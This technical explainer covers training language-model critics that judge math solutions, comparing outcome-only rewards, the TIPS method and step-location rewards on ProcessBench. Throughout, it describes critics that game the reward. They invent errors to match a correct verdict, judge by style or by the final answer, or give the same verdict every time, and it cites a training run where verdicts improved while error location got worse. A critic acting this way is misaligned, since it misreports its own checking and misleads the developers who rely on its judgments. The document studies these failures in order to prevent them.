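# Training changes that make outcome-rewarded math critics check solution steps

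## How a math critic is trained on outcomes, and how it can avoid checking steps

A math critic is a language model that reads a mathematical problem and a proposed solution, writes an examination of the solution (the critique), and judges whether the solution is correct (the verdict). The solution usually comes from another language model, the solver. Developers use critics to pick the best of several candidate solutions, filter training data, and supply the reward when they train a solver. The need for critics has grown as models write longer arguments. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes the step-by-step checking of AI-written proofs as a growing bottleneck.

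One way to train a critic is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The easiest scoring rule to apply needs only an answer key, and the critic is rewarded when its verdict agrees with the key. The reward doesn't depend on whether the critic examined the steps, so a critic can get a good deal of reward without examining them.

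### The critic's task and its labels

The critic receives the solution as a series of numbered steps, and its required output varies slightly between papers. In *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the critic returns a critique of each step, a verdict, and the text of the first wrong step, if any. In *DeepCritic* (2025), it returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), it reasons in writing, then labels every step and the final answer 1 or 0. Other prompts are looser. The one in *Critique to Verify* (2025) requires a numbered analysis followed by "True" only if the boxed answer is correct, which can be judged without reading the steps.

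A solution from the benchmark that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*, assembled makes a good running example. The problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solver, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, argued roughly as follows:

- Step 0: cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
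- Step 3: cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
- Step 4: therefore n = 28.

Step 2 is wrong because its formula drops a minus sign: cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The symmetry is real, but it gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which leads to the right answer, 152.

The outcome label is "incorrect" because 28 and 152 differ. Process labels apply to individual steps. Steps 0 and 1 are valid, and step 2 is not. Step 3 is harder to label because its trigonometry is correct but it depends on an earlier error. Fan et al. and Lafuente-Mercado et al. both count such steps as invalid, while Zheng et al. avoid the question by marking only the earliest error.

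The two kinds of label can disagree, mostly when the final answer is right. A wrong answer nearly always comes from a wrong step, but a right answer is much weaker evidence that the steps are valid. When Zheng and colleagues had experts read solutions with right answers, the experts found invalid steps in 3.5% of those on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), 32.2% on OlympiadBench (Olympiad-level problems) and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (also Olympiad-level, and the hardest of the four sets). The outcome label discourages step checking on solutions that reach a right answer through an invalid step, because a critic that spots the flaw and returns "incorrect" earns no reward.

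Process labels would avoid this, but human annotation is slow and expensive. PRM800K, a public set of human-marked solutions, took about 800,000 step labels. Monte Carlo labeling replaces the annotator with sampling, as in *Math-Shepherd* (2023). In a typical recipe, described in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a model completes the solution eight times from each step, and k is the number of completions that reach the right answer.

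Soft label = k/8. Hard label = 1 if k is at least 1, otherwise 0.

Such a label estimates the chance of reaching the answer from a step, not whether the step is valid. A capable model continuing from step 2 above might notice the missing minus sign, go back and arrive at 152. If even one of the eight completions does this, step 2 gets a hard label of "correct". A valid step gets a label of "incorrect" if all eight completions make mistakes later. Zhang and colleagues measured how much these errors hurt process reward models, which score each step and need not write a critique. A model trained on 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels found the first wrong step in 12.7% of flawed OlympiadBench solutions, while one trained on 264,000 samples with human labels found it in 35.7%.

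### The outcome reward and GRPO

For a critic, the outcome reward is:

r = 1 if the verdict matches the outcome label, otherwise 0.

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is the reinforcement learning method that most of this work uses. It samples several critiques of the same solution (eight, in the *LeanPRM* runs) and compares them with one another. Each critique's advantage is its reward measured against the group:

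advantage = r − mean reward of the group.

Training then raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of outputs with a negative one. Every token in an output gets the same advantage, so the critique's reasoning becomes more or less likely along with its verdict.

The critic might write three critiques of the cosine solution. Critique A explains the missing minus sign in step 2 and returns "incorrect". Critique B also returns "incorrect", but it cites the subtraction in step 1, which has no error. Critique C reports no errors and returns "correct". A and B each receive a reward of 1 and C receives 0, so the mean reward is 2/3.

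| Critique | Verdict | Error reported | Outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | incorrect (right) | step 2, the real error | 1 | +0.33 |
| B | incorrect (right) | step 1, an invented error | 1 | +0.33 |
| C | correct (wrong) | none | 0 | −0.67 |

A and B receive the same reward, so training reinforces the false complaint about subtraction exactly as strongly as the sound point about cosines. Some versions of GRPO, including the one Tian and colleagues start from, also divide by the group's standard deviation. That changes the advantages to about +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, but A and B remain tied. If critiques like C disappear as training goes on, a group made up only of critiques like A and B has equal rewards and zero advantages. This solution then no longer updates the model, even though some critiques of it are still false.

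Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered the same problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained a critic for proofs, which have no final answer to look up, and rewarded it according to how close its score (0, 0.5 or 1) came to a human expert's score. On a flawed proof, the critic could still get the full reward by giving the right score and inventing the issues. A more careful label for the whole solution does not prevent this, because the reward still ignores which error the critic reports.

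Critiques like B are common enough to worry about. For *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people grade critiques from CriticBench, an older benchmark that counts a critique as good whenever its verdict is right. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but nearly a third of those critiques (26.0% of all cases) were poor. This suggests there will be plenty of such critiques for GRPO to reinforce, though the figures come from a general benchmark and don't measure what outcome training does to a critic.

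A and B tie within one group, but over thousands of solutions, a critic that really checks steps may reach the right verdict more often than one that makes things up. Fan and colleagues report that outcome reward alone strengthens step checking in several models. Whether it does so depends on how much more often checking leads to the right verdict than easier methods do.

### Shortcuts to a right verdict

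A critic can solve the problem itself and compare answers. If it gets 152 and the solution says 28, it can return "incorrect" without reading step 2. Tang and colleagues tried to prevent this in a test where models had to critique a solution and correct it, by tuning their prompt and adding a check against models that simply wrote a new solution. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found across 15 models that those better at solving problems were generally better at verifying solutions. This would be expected if models verify largely by solving the problem themselves, but mathematical skill that helps with both tasks would produce the same correlation.

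Judging by the final answer takes even less effort. The critic checks only whether the last line is plausible, so 28 passes because it is an integer in the required range. The best evidence comes from process reward models rather than critics. In four open models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the last step, which normally contains the answer, had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions.

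A critic can also judge a solution by its style. Tian and colleagues collected solutions by three solvers to the same problems with the same final answers, so that only the reasoning and wording differed. They measured a critic's leniency as the share of wrong solutions it accepted minus the share of right solutions it rejected. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the difference was 66 points on its own solutions and 2.5 on those by a Mistral model. Critics were more lenient when a solution had lower perplexity, meaning that its text was more predictable to the critic. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that critics are also lenient toward wrong solutions from other models in their own family. Reinforcement learning does not necessarily fix this. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), it improved the judging of proofs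 but not precision on final answers, which the paper attributes to models rewarding style or procedure over validity.

A cruder way to avoid checking steps is to give the same verdict every time. A critic that always returns "incorrect" earns half the available reward on a balanced training set, and more if most of the solutions are flawed. Once a critic does this consistently, GRPO does little to correct it, because when every critique in a group gives the same verdict, the rewards are equal and the advantages are zero. Tian and colleagues warn of a drift towards "correct" instead, because full reward is easier to get on sound solutions.

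Finally, the critic can write a critique that does not support its verdict. For example, it may mark every step correct and then return "incorrect", perhaps because the solution's answer differs from the critic's own. A prompt for reviewing critiques in *ScalePRM* (2025) lists this mismatch among common errors. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give no reward when a verdict contradicts the critic's own step labels. That rule catches open contradictions, but it would miss critique B because the invented error is consistent with the verdict.

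A critic can also combine these habits. Critique B might come from a critic that solved the problem, saw that 28 was wrong and then had to blame something.

### Measuring step checking with ProcessBench

Testing whether a critic checks steps requires solutions whose errors people have already located. ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions, written by twelve models from the Qwen and Llama families, to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to mark the earliest error, if any, in each solution. Three annotators read each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mainly because the annotators disagreed, which left 2,221 with errors and 1,179 without.

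On a flawed solution the critic scores only if it returns the exact position of the first wrong step. On a sound one it scores only if it reports no error. With a for the accuracy on flawed solutions and b for the accuracy on sound ones, the benchmark's F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A critic with 90% accuracy on sound solutions and 30% on flawed ones gets 2 × 30 × 90 / 120 = 45, although its plain average is 60. A critic that approves every solution gets 0. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) also uses a harmonic mean to penalize critics that do well on one class and fail on the other.

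Real models are often this lopsided. On the GSM8K part, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct passed every sound solution but located the error in only 15.5% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 26.8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located the error in 44.4% of the flawed solutions but passed only 6.2% of the sound ones, for an F1 of 10.9.

ProcessBench separates critique A, which earns credit, from critique B, which earns none. It also contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, and comparing answers gives the wrong verdict on those. When Zhang and colleagues ran process reward models on these cases, every open model except their own two averaged below 50%. Training only on solving problems does not seem to be enough either. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way, its ProcessBench F1 fell from 74.3 to 71.2.

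Scores near the top of the scale need careful interpretation. In the same *LeanPRM* tests, three recent Claude models scored between 84.5 and 84.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.8, while the much older o1-mini had scored 87.9 in the benchmark's first evaluation. Prompts differ between papers, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels on the hardest problems may be wrong. A before-and-after comparison within one paper is therefore more informative than a ranking across several, and a two-point gain at 85 is much weaker evidence of improvement than a fifteen-point gain at 60.

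F1 also doesn't measure whether the critic explains the error correctly. Fan and colleagues had two PhD-level annotators read their critic's output on 60 ProcessBench solutions. The critic located the first error in 47 of them and explained it accurately in 38 of those 47, so about one in five correctly located errors came with a faulty explanation.

A change to training succeeds if the critic finds the first wrong step more often, does not reject sound solutions more often, and reports real errors that support its verdict. More accurate verdicts alone are poor evidence that any of these conditions is met. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on outcome reward, its verdict accuracy rose quickly, but its ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then fell.

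## When outcome reward alone produces step checking

Some critics trained only with an answer key get better at finding the first wrong step as their verdicts improve, so they need no change to their reward, data or labels. Others improve only their verdicts. It is worth checking early which kind a training run is producing, because step labels and extra rewards cost money and have side effects.

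Outcome reward depends only on the verdict, so it encourages step checking only when checking makes the verdict more accurate. Suppose that half of a critic's samples check the steps and reach the right verdict 85% of the time, while the other half judge by how the final answer looks and are right 60% of the time. The mean reward is 0.725. Critiques that check steps have an average advantage of +0.125, the others average −0.125, and GRPO moves the critic towards checking. Now suppose that a surface cue in the data raises the accuracy of judging by appearance to 84%. The average advantages shrink to +0.005 and −0.005, and GRPO barely moves the critic towards checking.

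### How TIPS works

Fan and colleagues call their method Thinking-Induced Process Supervision, or TIPS. After writing out its reasoning, the critic labels every step and the final answer 1 or 0. For the cosine solution in the previous section, the right output is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 for the steps and 0 for the answer. Only the answer's label affects the reward, so a critic that marked all five steps valid and the answer wrong would get the same reward.

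GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so the outcome reward also affects the step labels. After training, users take these labels as the critic's judgment of each step, although no part of the reward measured whether the labels were correct.

Keeping the two judgments separate also lets a critic flag an invalid step in a solution with the right answer without losing its reward. It can mark the step 0 and the answer 1 and still get the full reward, though it gains nothing by finding the flaw.

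The math runs were small. Fan and colleagues sampled 3,200 solutions from SCAN-Pro, a public dataset built on the MATH training problems, and went through them once in 100 batches of 32. They used eight GPUs and allowed up to 16,000 tokens per response.

### Why accurate verdicts can require information about the steps

Fan and colleagues support the method with an argument from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p has entropy

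h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Before writing anything, the critic has an internal representation of the problem and the solution. Let U be the uncertainty about the outcome label that remains given this representation.
2. After the reasoning, the critic's verdict is wrong in a fraction e of cases. Anyone who knows the verdict has at most h(e) bits of uncertainty left about the outcome label (a case of Fano's inequality), and knowing the reasoning too cannot increase that. The reasoning must therefore supply at least U − h(e) bits about the outcome.
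3. Part of this information might have nothing to do with which steps are valid. Let V be the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the validity of every step were known as well. The unrelated part cannot be larger than V.

Putting these together gives the bound:

information about step validity in the reasoning ≥ U − h(e) − V.

For example, a critic might have U = 0.9 bits of uncertainty, about as much as a guess that is right 68% of the time. Its verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, so h(e) = 0.47 bits. Knowing which steps are valid would leave V = 0.2 bits of uncertainty, about as much as a guess that is right 97% of the time. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.9 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.23 bits about the steps.

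A surface cue can lower the bound. If long solutions in the training set are usually wrong, for instance, the critic's representation may already predict the outcome quite well, and U might fall to 0.5 bits. The bound becomes 0.5 − 0.47 − 0.2 = −0.17, which guarantees nothing because information is never negative. A U of 0.5 bits corresponds to a guess that is right about 89% of the time, so a critic with 90% accuracy could have got nearly all of that accuracy from the cue.

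Even a bound well above zero does not guarantee that the critic can locate the first wrong step. The bound cannot exceed 1 bit because U cannot, and picking out the first wrong step from eight equally likely candidates takes 3 bits. A critic can also satisfy the bound by solving the problem afresh, without looking at any of the solution's steps. If it gets 152 and the solution says 28, its reasoning reveals that at least one step is invalid, which counts as information about the steps. The argument therefore shows when outcome reward can encourage step checking, but experiments are needed to establish whether the critic learns to locate errors.

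### What TIPS achieved

The main experiments used two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The Instruct version is tuned to follow instructions, and the Thinking version to write long reasoning before it answers. TIPS raised the Instruct version's ProcessBench F1 from 63.8 to 77.7 and the Thinking version's from 60.3 to 85.2. Both improved on all four problem sets. The Instruct version gained about 20 points on GSM8K's grade-school problems and 11 on each of the two Olympiad-level sets.

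The 25-point gain of the Thinking version probably overstates how much it learned, because training seems to have brought out an ability to check steps that it largely already had. Before training, its lowest score was on GSM8K, the easiest set (52.1, against 70.1 on MATH), which looks more like trouble with the task format or with reporting errors than a lack of mathematical skill. It was also already good at choosing among solutions. When Fan and colleagues had it pick one of eight candidate answers per problem, its average accuracy across five benchmarks was 72.8% before TIPS and 73.3% after, compared with 67.8% for majority voting and a maximum of 78.1% for perfect selection.

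Written reasoning turned out to be essential. In one ablation, Fan and colleagues had the Instruct version output its labels directly, with no reasoning first:

| Measure | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| F1 before training | 63.8 | 47.5 |
| Change in F1 | +13.9 | +0.7 |
| Change in verdict accuracy | +17.6 | −5.6 |
| Average output length (tokens) | 1,829 | 48 |
| Entropy of outputs | 0.31 | 0.002 |

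The entropy figures suggest a cause. Without reasoning, the critic's samples for a given solution were almost identical, so they earned the same reward and GRPO had no reward differences to learn from. Older methods that derive step scores from outcome labels without written reasoning also did badly. Fan and colleagues retrained two of them, AutoPSV and ImplicitPRM, on the same Instruct model. With the same 3,200 solutions, AutoPSV scored 28.6 and ImplicitPRM 26.7. With 197,000 solutions, their scores rose to only 45.3 and 41.5.

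Another possible explanation for the gains is that TIPS simply makes the model better at mathematics. To test this, Fan and colleagues trained the Instruct version to solve problems, rewarding correct final answers, and compared the models on two 2026 competitions.

| Model | AIME 2026 (%) | HMMT February 2026 (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 53.3 | 36.4 | 63.8 |
| Same model after solver training | 55.8 | 33.3 | 62.8 |
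| Same model after TIPS | 53.3 | 31.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 80.0 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Same model after TIPS | 80.8 | 54.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 86.7 | 74.2 | 80.3 |

Solver training did not improve error location, and TIPS did little to improve solving. The small decline after solver training is consistent with the drop that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues saw in a model of the same size.

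Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, found evidence on the other side. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base only to solve problems, and its ProcessBench F1 rose along with its accuracy. On GSM8K and MATH, F1 climbed steeply in the first 80 training steps, ahead of accuracy. The most likely reason for the disagreement is the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B-Base had no prior training to follow instructions, and almost any reinforcement learning on mathematics would teach it to reason at length and keep to a format, both of which help a critic. Qwen3-4B Instruct could already do these things. Solver training may therefore be useful preparation for a base model, but it is a poor substitute for critic training in one already trained to follow instructions.

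In the human audit mentioned earlier, the TIPS-trained Instruct version correctly identified both the location of the error and the reason for it in 38 of 60 solutions (63%). With only 15 solutions from each problem set, the margin of error on the overall figure is about 12 percentage points either way. Fan and colleagues did not audit the untrained model, so it is unclear whether outcome reward improved the explanations.

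The effect was weaker outside mathematics, as the bound would predict. Fan and colleagues trained critics on records of AI agents using tools. An agent can fail such a task by omitting a necessary action, even if every action it took was reasonable. Step validity therefore predicts the outcome less well, so V is larger. Accuracy at finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average across three models, though one model got worse on one of the four task sets.

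Two other projects report that critics can learn to locate errors without step labels or to judge proofs after training on final answers. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reached an F1 of 77.1 with a 14-billion-parameter model, though its full recipe also rewards critiques that lead to successful corrections. *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) rewarded only the verdict, with +1 for a right one and −1 for a wrong one. It started from a model trained for long reasoning and used PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO. As accuracy on solutions to AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, responses grew longer.

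It is harder to say how much of this was step checking. Shi and Jin found that the trained critic had a habit of going through the solution's steps in order and another of substituting conclusions back into the problem. Substitution can show that an answer is wrong without locating the faulty step. In the cosine example, cos 28° is about 0.88 and cos 568° is about −0.88, which is enough to reject the answer 28. Proofs are a better test because they have no final answer to substitute. Shi and Jin changed the prompt to ask about each step and had experts review the critic's judgments of ten Olympiad proofs. The critic accepted both sound proofs and found problems in seven of the eight flawed ones. Ten proofs is a very small sample, and a critic that rejected every proof would have been right on eight, but accepting both sound proofs is some evidence that this critic wasn't simply rejecting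 everything.

### When verdicts improve and error location gets worse

The clearest failure of TIPS is the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct run from the previous section, in which F1 peaked early and then fell while verdict accuracy rose. Fan and colleagues ran the same training on a distilled counterpart, which its developers had fine-tuned on reasoning written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. In the distilled model, both measures rose and then held steady.

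Their explanation is that the weaker model learned a shortcut, predicting whether a solution was wrong while its judgments of individual steps stayed incomplete or poorly supported. The distilled model, on this account, already tended to work through solutions step by step, and the outcome reward reinforced that tendency. This is plausible, but it rests on one pair of models, and distillation may also have changed other relevant factors, such as how long the model reasons or how reliably it follows the output format. Fan and colleagues do list Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct among the models whose F1 scores improved with TIPS, so the problem seems to have been training for too long.

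Measurements of untrained models fit this account. Feng and colleagues measured an F1 of 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 53.0 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 83.7 for QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct located only 40.6% of the errors and passed only 33.2% of the error-free solutions.

Feng and colleagues also sorted the ProcessBench problems by whether each model could solve them. By their counts, Qwen2.5-32B judged 73% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 31% when it could not. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 83% and 72%. Some decline is expected because problems a model cannot solve are also harder to check, but a drop as large as Qwen2.5-32B's is consistent with a critic that relies heavily on its own answer. QwQ-32B is therefore a much better starting point for a critic that has to judge solutions to problems it cannot solve.

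However, solving the problem can also help a critic find errors. When Feng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct its own solution as a reference, its F1 on MATH rose from 49.0 to 64.6. A critic with a second derivation can look for where the two diverge, but solving becomes a shortcut if the critic compares only the answers.

For models that might stop checking steps during training, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did, Fan and colleagues suggest ending training once verdict accuracy has levelled off and responses have started to get shorter. This rule needs no step labels. Checking every step takes many tokens, so a critic that stops doing so will usually write less, and if its verdicts have stopped improving, the shorter responses bring no gain in accuracy. Fan and colleagues report that the rule limited the damage in their experiments.

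The rule remains a heuristic. A critic may write less because it has stopped repeating itself, and a critic that invents errors at length would not trigger the rule. Rising verdict accuracy is also weak evidence that a critic is getting better at locating errors. Fan and colleagues tracked both measures in three models during training and found correlations between 0.78 and 1.00, but any two quantities that both rise over a run will be correlated. The two measures can also diverge, as they did in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

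### Showing the critic examples before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model already sometimes produces. If a model hardly ever writes a proper critique, developers can first fine-tune it on example critiques. Mirror-Critique, the method in *Critique to Verify*, does this because the base Qwen2.5-Math models it starts from could not write critiques. When asked for one, they sometimes repeated the instructions or copied the solution.

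To build the training examples, the team saved the solutions that a solver wrote during GRPO training. It then gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each problem with one of these solutions and a reference solution, and asked for a critique. The team told the model not to mention the reference, so that the critique would read as if written without one. Only critiques whose verdict matched the answer key were kept, which left 170,000 training examples for a 1.5-billion-parameter critic and 116,000 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

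Seeing the reference makes it much easier to say where a solution goes wrong, but the filter checks only the verdict, so false critiques with right verdicts get through. The team manually checked samples of 30 and found that 77% to 80% of the critiques were accurate. Roughly one example in five therefore taught the critic to give the right verdict for a bad reason, as critique B did with the cosine solution.

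After fine-tuning, the team trained the critic by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, using solutions to problems the solver got right less than 60% of the time. In an early run, about three quarters of the solutions were wrong, and the critic soon answered "False" to everything. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this. The team then used each critic to weight the votes among 16 candidate answers per problem. It also computed an honesty score by giving +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 when the system declined to answer, then multiplying the average by 100.

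| Critic | Accuracy, examples only (%) | Accuracy after RL (%) | Honesty, examples only | Honesty after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55.5 | 58.2 | 20.5 | 32.7 |
| 7B | 62.2 | 63.0 | 30.2 | 31.3 |

Simple majority voting reached 55.7% and 61.8%, so the examples alone gave almost no advantage in accuracy. Reinforcement learning helped the small critic noticeably and the larger one only a little. Mirror-Critique shows that example critiques can make outcome training possible for a model that could not otherwise start it, and that the training then improves verdicts. But none of these measures requires the critic to find an error, so they don't show whether the resulting critic checks steps.

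The quality of examples may matter more than their number, though the evidence for this comes from solvers, not critics. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks with a reward for the final answer. They measured how much the answer depended on the written reasoning by cutting the reasoning off at successive points and checking whether the model's prediction changed. This dependence fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended near zero on 18, which means the answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began. Tasks with more dependence before training tended to have more afterward.

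Yu and colleagues then took eight of the worst tasks and, before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on worked explanations by a stronger model, o3-mini, with the final answers left out. With 64 explanations, the dependence score ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them, and with 512 it was no higher. Most of these tasks were puzzles and manipulations of matrices or bits, which differ from a critic's job, but the experiment suggests that a trainer with a weak starting model should try a few dozen carefully checked critiques before generating a hundred thousand unchecked ones.

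### Checks to run before changing anything

A trainer can estimate how well shortcuts would work before reinforcement learning begins. One test is to train a small classifier, or the critic itself without written reasoning, to predict the outcome label. Its accuracy shows how well surface cues predict the label. Another test is to give the critic the problem and final answer without the steps, which shows how accurately it can judge the answer by solving the problem itself. If either accuracy is close to what the critic reaches with the full solution and time to reason, checking the steps will earn little extra reward.

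Shi and Jin dealt with one such cue, problem difficulty, before training. Their solver wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and they dropped problems where all the solutions were right or all were wrong, because a critic could do well on those by recognizing how hard the problem was. Keeping those problems in the training set gave lower accuracy, and the gap widened during training.

The samples for each solution also need to disagree. If a critic judges a solution correctly with probability p, and its eight samples are independent, the chance that all eight get the same reward is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This chance is 6% at p = 0.7, 43% at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.99. A critic whose verdicts are already accurate therefore learns very little from each batch, even if its critiques are still poor.

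Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, give an extreme case from outside mathematics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request, a task where a program can compute the true reasons exactly. When they rewarded only the right decision word, nearly every sample earned the reward from the start, and 137 of 150 training steps provided no learning signal. The score for citing the true reasons went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error. Rewarding the reasons themselves raised it to 0.871 on average. A math critic usually has more room to improve its verdicts, but late in a run or on easy problems, nearly all of them can earn the reward too. Training on harder solutions, where its verdicts still vary, would restore the signal.

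If these checks find no problem, a pilot with outcome reward alone takes little compute, since the TIPS runs needed only 100 batches. Along with verdict accuracy, the trainer should regularly measure how often the critic locates the error in flawed solutions and how often it accepts sound ones. If error location improves and acceptance holds up, the reward can stay as it is for now, although someone should still read a sample of the critiques to check the explanations. If only verdict accuracy improves, more of the same training is unlikely to help and, judging by the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct results, may do harm.

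Measuring the share of errors the critic locates takes a few hundred solutions in which people have marked the first error. With 200 flawed solutions, the standard error of that share is at most about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to reveal a large decline. These solutions have to be different from the ones in the final test, because choosing the best checkpoint on a set of solutions inflates the score on that set.

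## Rewarding the critic for finding the first wrong step

If a pilot run improves a critic's verdicts but not its ability to locate errors, the trainer can reward the critic for finding the first wrong step. Many critics already report this step, so a rule can compare it with a process label and reward a match. This requires step-level labels, which an answer key doesn't provide. The trainer also has to decide how much reward to give a critic that correctly rejects a flawed solution but misidentifies the first error.

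### Why a location is harder to guess than a verdict

A critic that guesses whether a solution is correct will be right half the time, but naming the first wrong step in a solution with n steps means choosing among n + 1 answers, one for each step and one for "no error". Solving the problem independently does little to help the critic choose the right step. If it rejects the cosine solution because its own answer differs, and then blames one of the five steps at random, it is right only 20% of the time. A critic that finds the error in step 2 is right every time, so GRPO can reinforce checking the steps.

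A guess can do better than one in n, because errors are not spread evenly. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 2,202 solutions with expert-marked errors. The solutions average about seven steps, and most first errors come early. A critic that always picks the same early step could therefore earn a fair amount of reward. The trainer can measure this beforehand by counting how many flawed training solutions have their first error at the most common position.

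Location labels can also correct the reward on solutions that reach a right answer through an invalid step, because the critic is rewarded for naming that step. But the training set has to include such solutions, and automatic labeling tends to remove them. Tian and colleagues dropped every solution whose step labels disagreed with its outcome label. In a set like theirs, comparing final answers still gives the right verdict every time, so only the location part of the reward requires the critic to read the steps.

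### Exact match and partial credit

The simplest location reward is exact match:

r = 1 if the critic returns the labeled position (or "no error" for a sound solution), otherwise 0.

This reward often gives the critic no training signal on hard solutions, because every critique in the group gets a reward of 0. If each critique has a 5% chance of naming the first wrong step, all eight critiques in a group miss it 66% of the time.

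Tian and colleagues use a graded reward instead:

- r = 0.8 if the solution is sound and the critic passes it;
- r = 0.6 + location score if the solution is flawed and the critic rejects it;
- r = 0 otherwise.

The location score is an F1 score from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the step the critic quotes matches the labeled step. It is unrelated to the F1 of ProcessBench. Tian and colleagues round the location score to one decimal place so that tiny differences in wording have no effect. A critique in the required format earns a further 0.1. They chose the values 0.8 and 0.6 by experiment.

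Wu and colleagues give credit for near misses:

r = −1 if the verdict is wrong, otherwise λ^d,

where d is the number of steps between the critic's position and the expert's, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Passing a sound solution earns 1. They designed this reward for difficult solutions, where exact matches are rare.

The table shows how the rewards differ on the three critiques of the cosine solution, assuming that λ is 0.5 and that the step quoted in critique B gets a location score of 0. Advantages are in brackets.

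| Critique | Exact match | Graded | Near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rejects, names step 2 (the real error) | 1 (+0.67) | 1.6 (+0.87) | 1 (+0.83) |
| B: rejects, names step 1 (an invented error) | 0 (−0.33) | 0.6 (−0.13) | 0.5 (+0.33) |
| C: passes the solution | 0 (−0.33) | 0 (−0.73) | −1 (−1.17) |

All three rewards break the tie between A and B. The exact-match reward ties B with C instead, so the critic gets no credit for noticing that something is wrong. The graded reward ranks all three sensibly, but it still gives 0.6 to a rejection that makes up the error's location. This matters most when no critique in the group finds the real error. In a group with equal numbers of critiques like B and C, B gets an advantage of +0.3, and training reinforces its false complaint about subtraction. The near-miss reward reinforces B even when A is in the group, only because step 1 is next to step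 2.

Partial credit therefore lets the critic learn from hard solutions, but it partly trains the critic to get the verdict right, which the critic can do through shortcuts.

### How the reward shifts the verdict

Tian and colleagues graded their reward to avoid the drift towards "correct" that they expect from a 0–1 reward, where sound solutions are the easier way to full reward. A short calculation shows how large that drift could be. Let p be the critic's estimate of the chance that a solution is sound, and s the location score it can expect when it rejects a flawed one. Under exact match, saying "correct" earns p on average and rejecting earns (1 − p)s. Saying "correct" pays better when

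p > s / (1 + s).

With s = 0.4, the threshold is 0.4 / 1.4, or 29%. A critic that is 70% sure a solution is flawed gives it a 30% chance of being correct, so it would still get a higher expected reward by passing it. This problem arises only when the reward requires the critic to locate the first wrong step, because the threshold is always 50% if the reward depends on the verdict alone.

Under the graded reward, saying "correct" earns 0.8p and rejecting earns (1 − p)(0.6 + s), so the threshold is

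p > (0.6 + s) / (1.4 + s).

With s = 0.4, this is 1.0 / 1.8, or 56%. The critic can earn the 0.1 for format either way, so it cancels out. For the near-miss reward, the same reasoning gives (1 + s) / (3 + s), where s is the average near-miss credit.

| Expected location score | Exact match | Graded | Near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 43% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 29% | 56% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 64% | 47% |
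| 1 | 50% | 67% | 50% |

Exact match and the near-miss reward make a weak critic too lenient, but this bias disappears as the critic learns to locate errors. The graded reward makes the critic stricter as it improves. Under the graded reward, a critic that always finds the error should reject a solution even when it considers the solution 60% likely to be sound.

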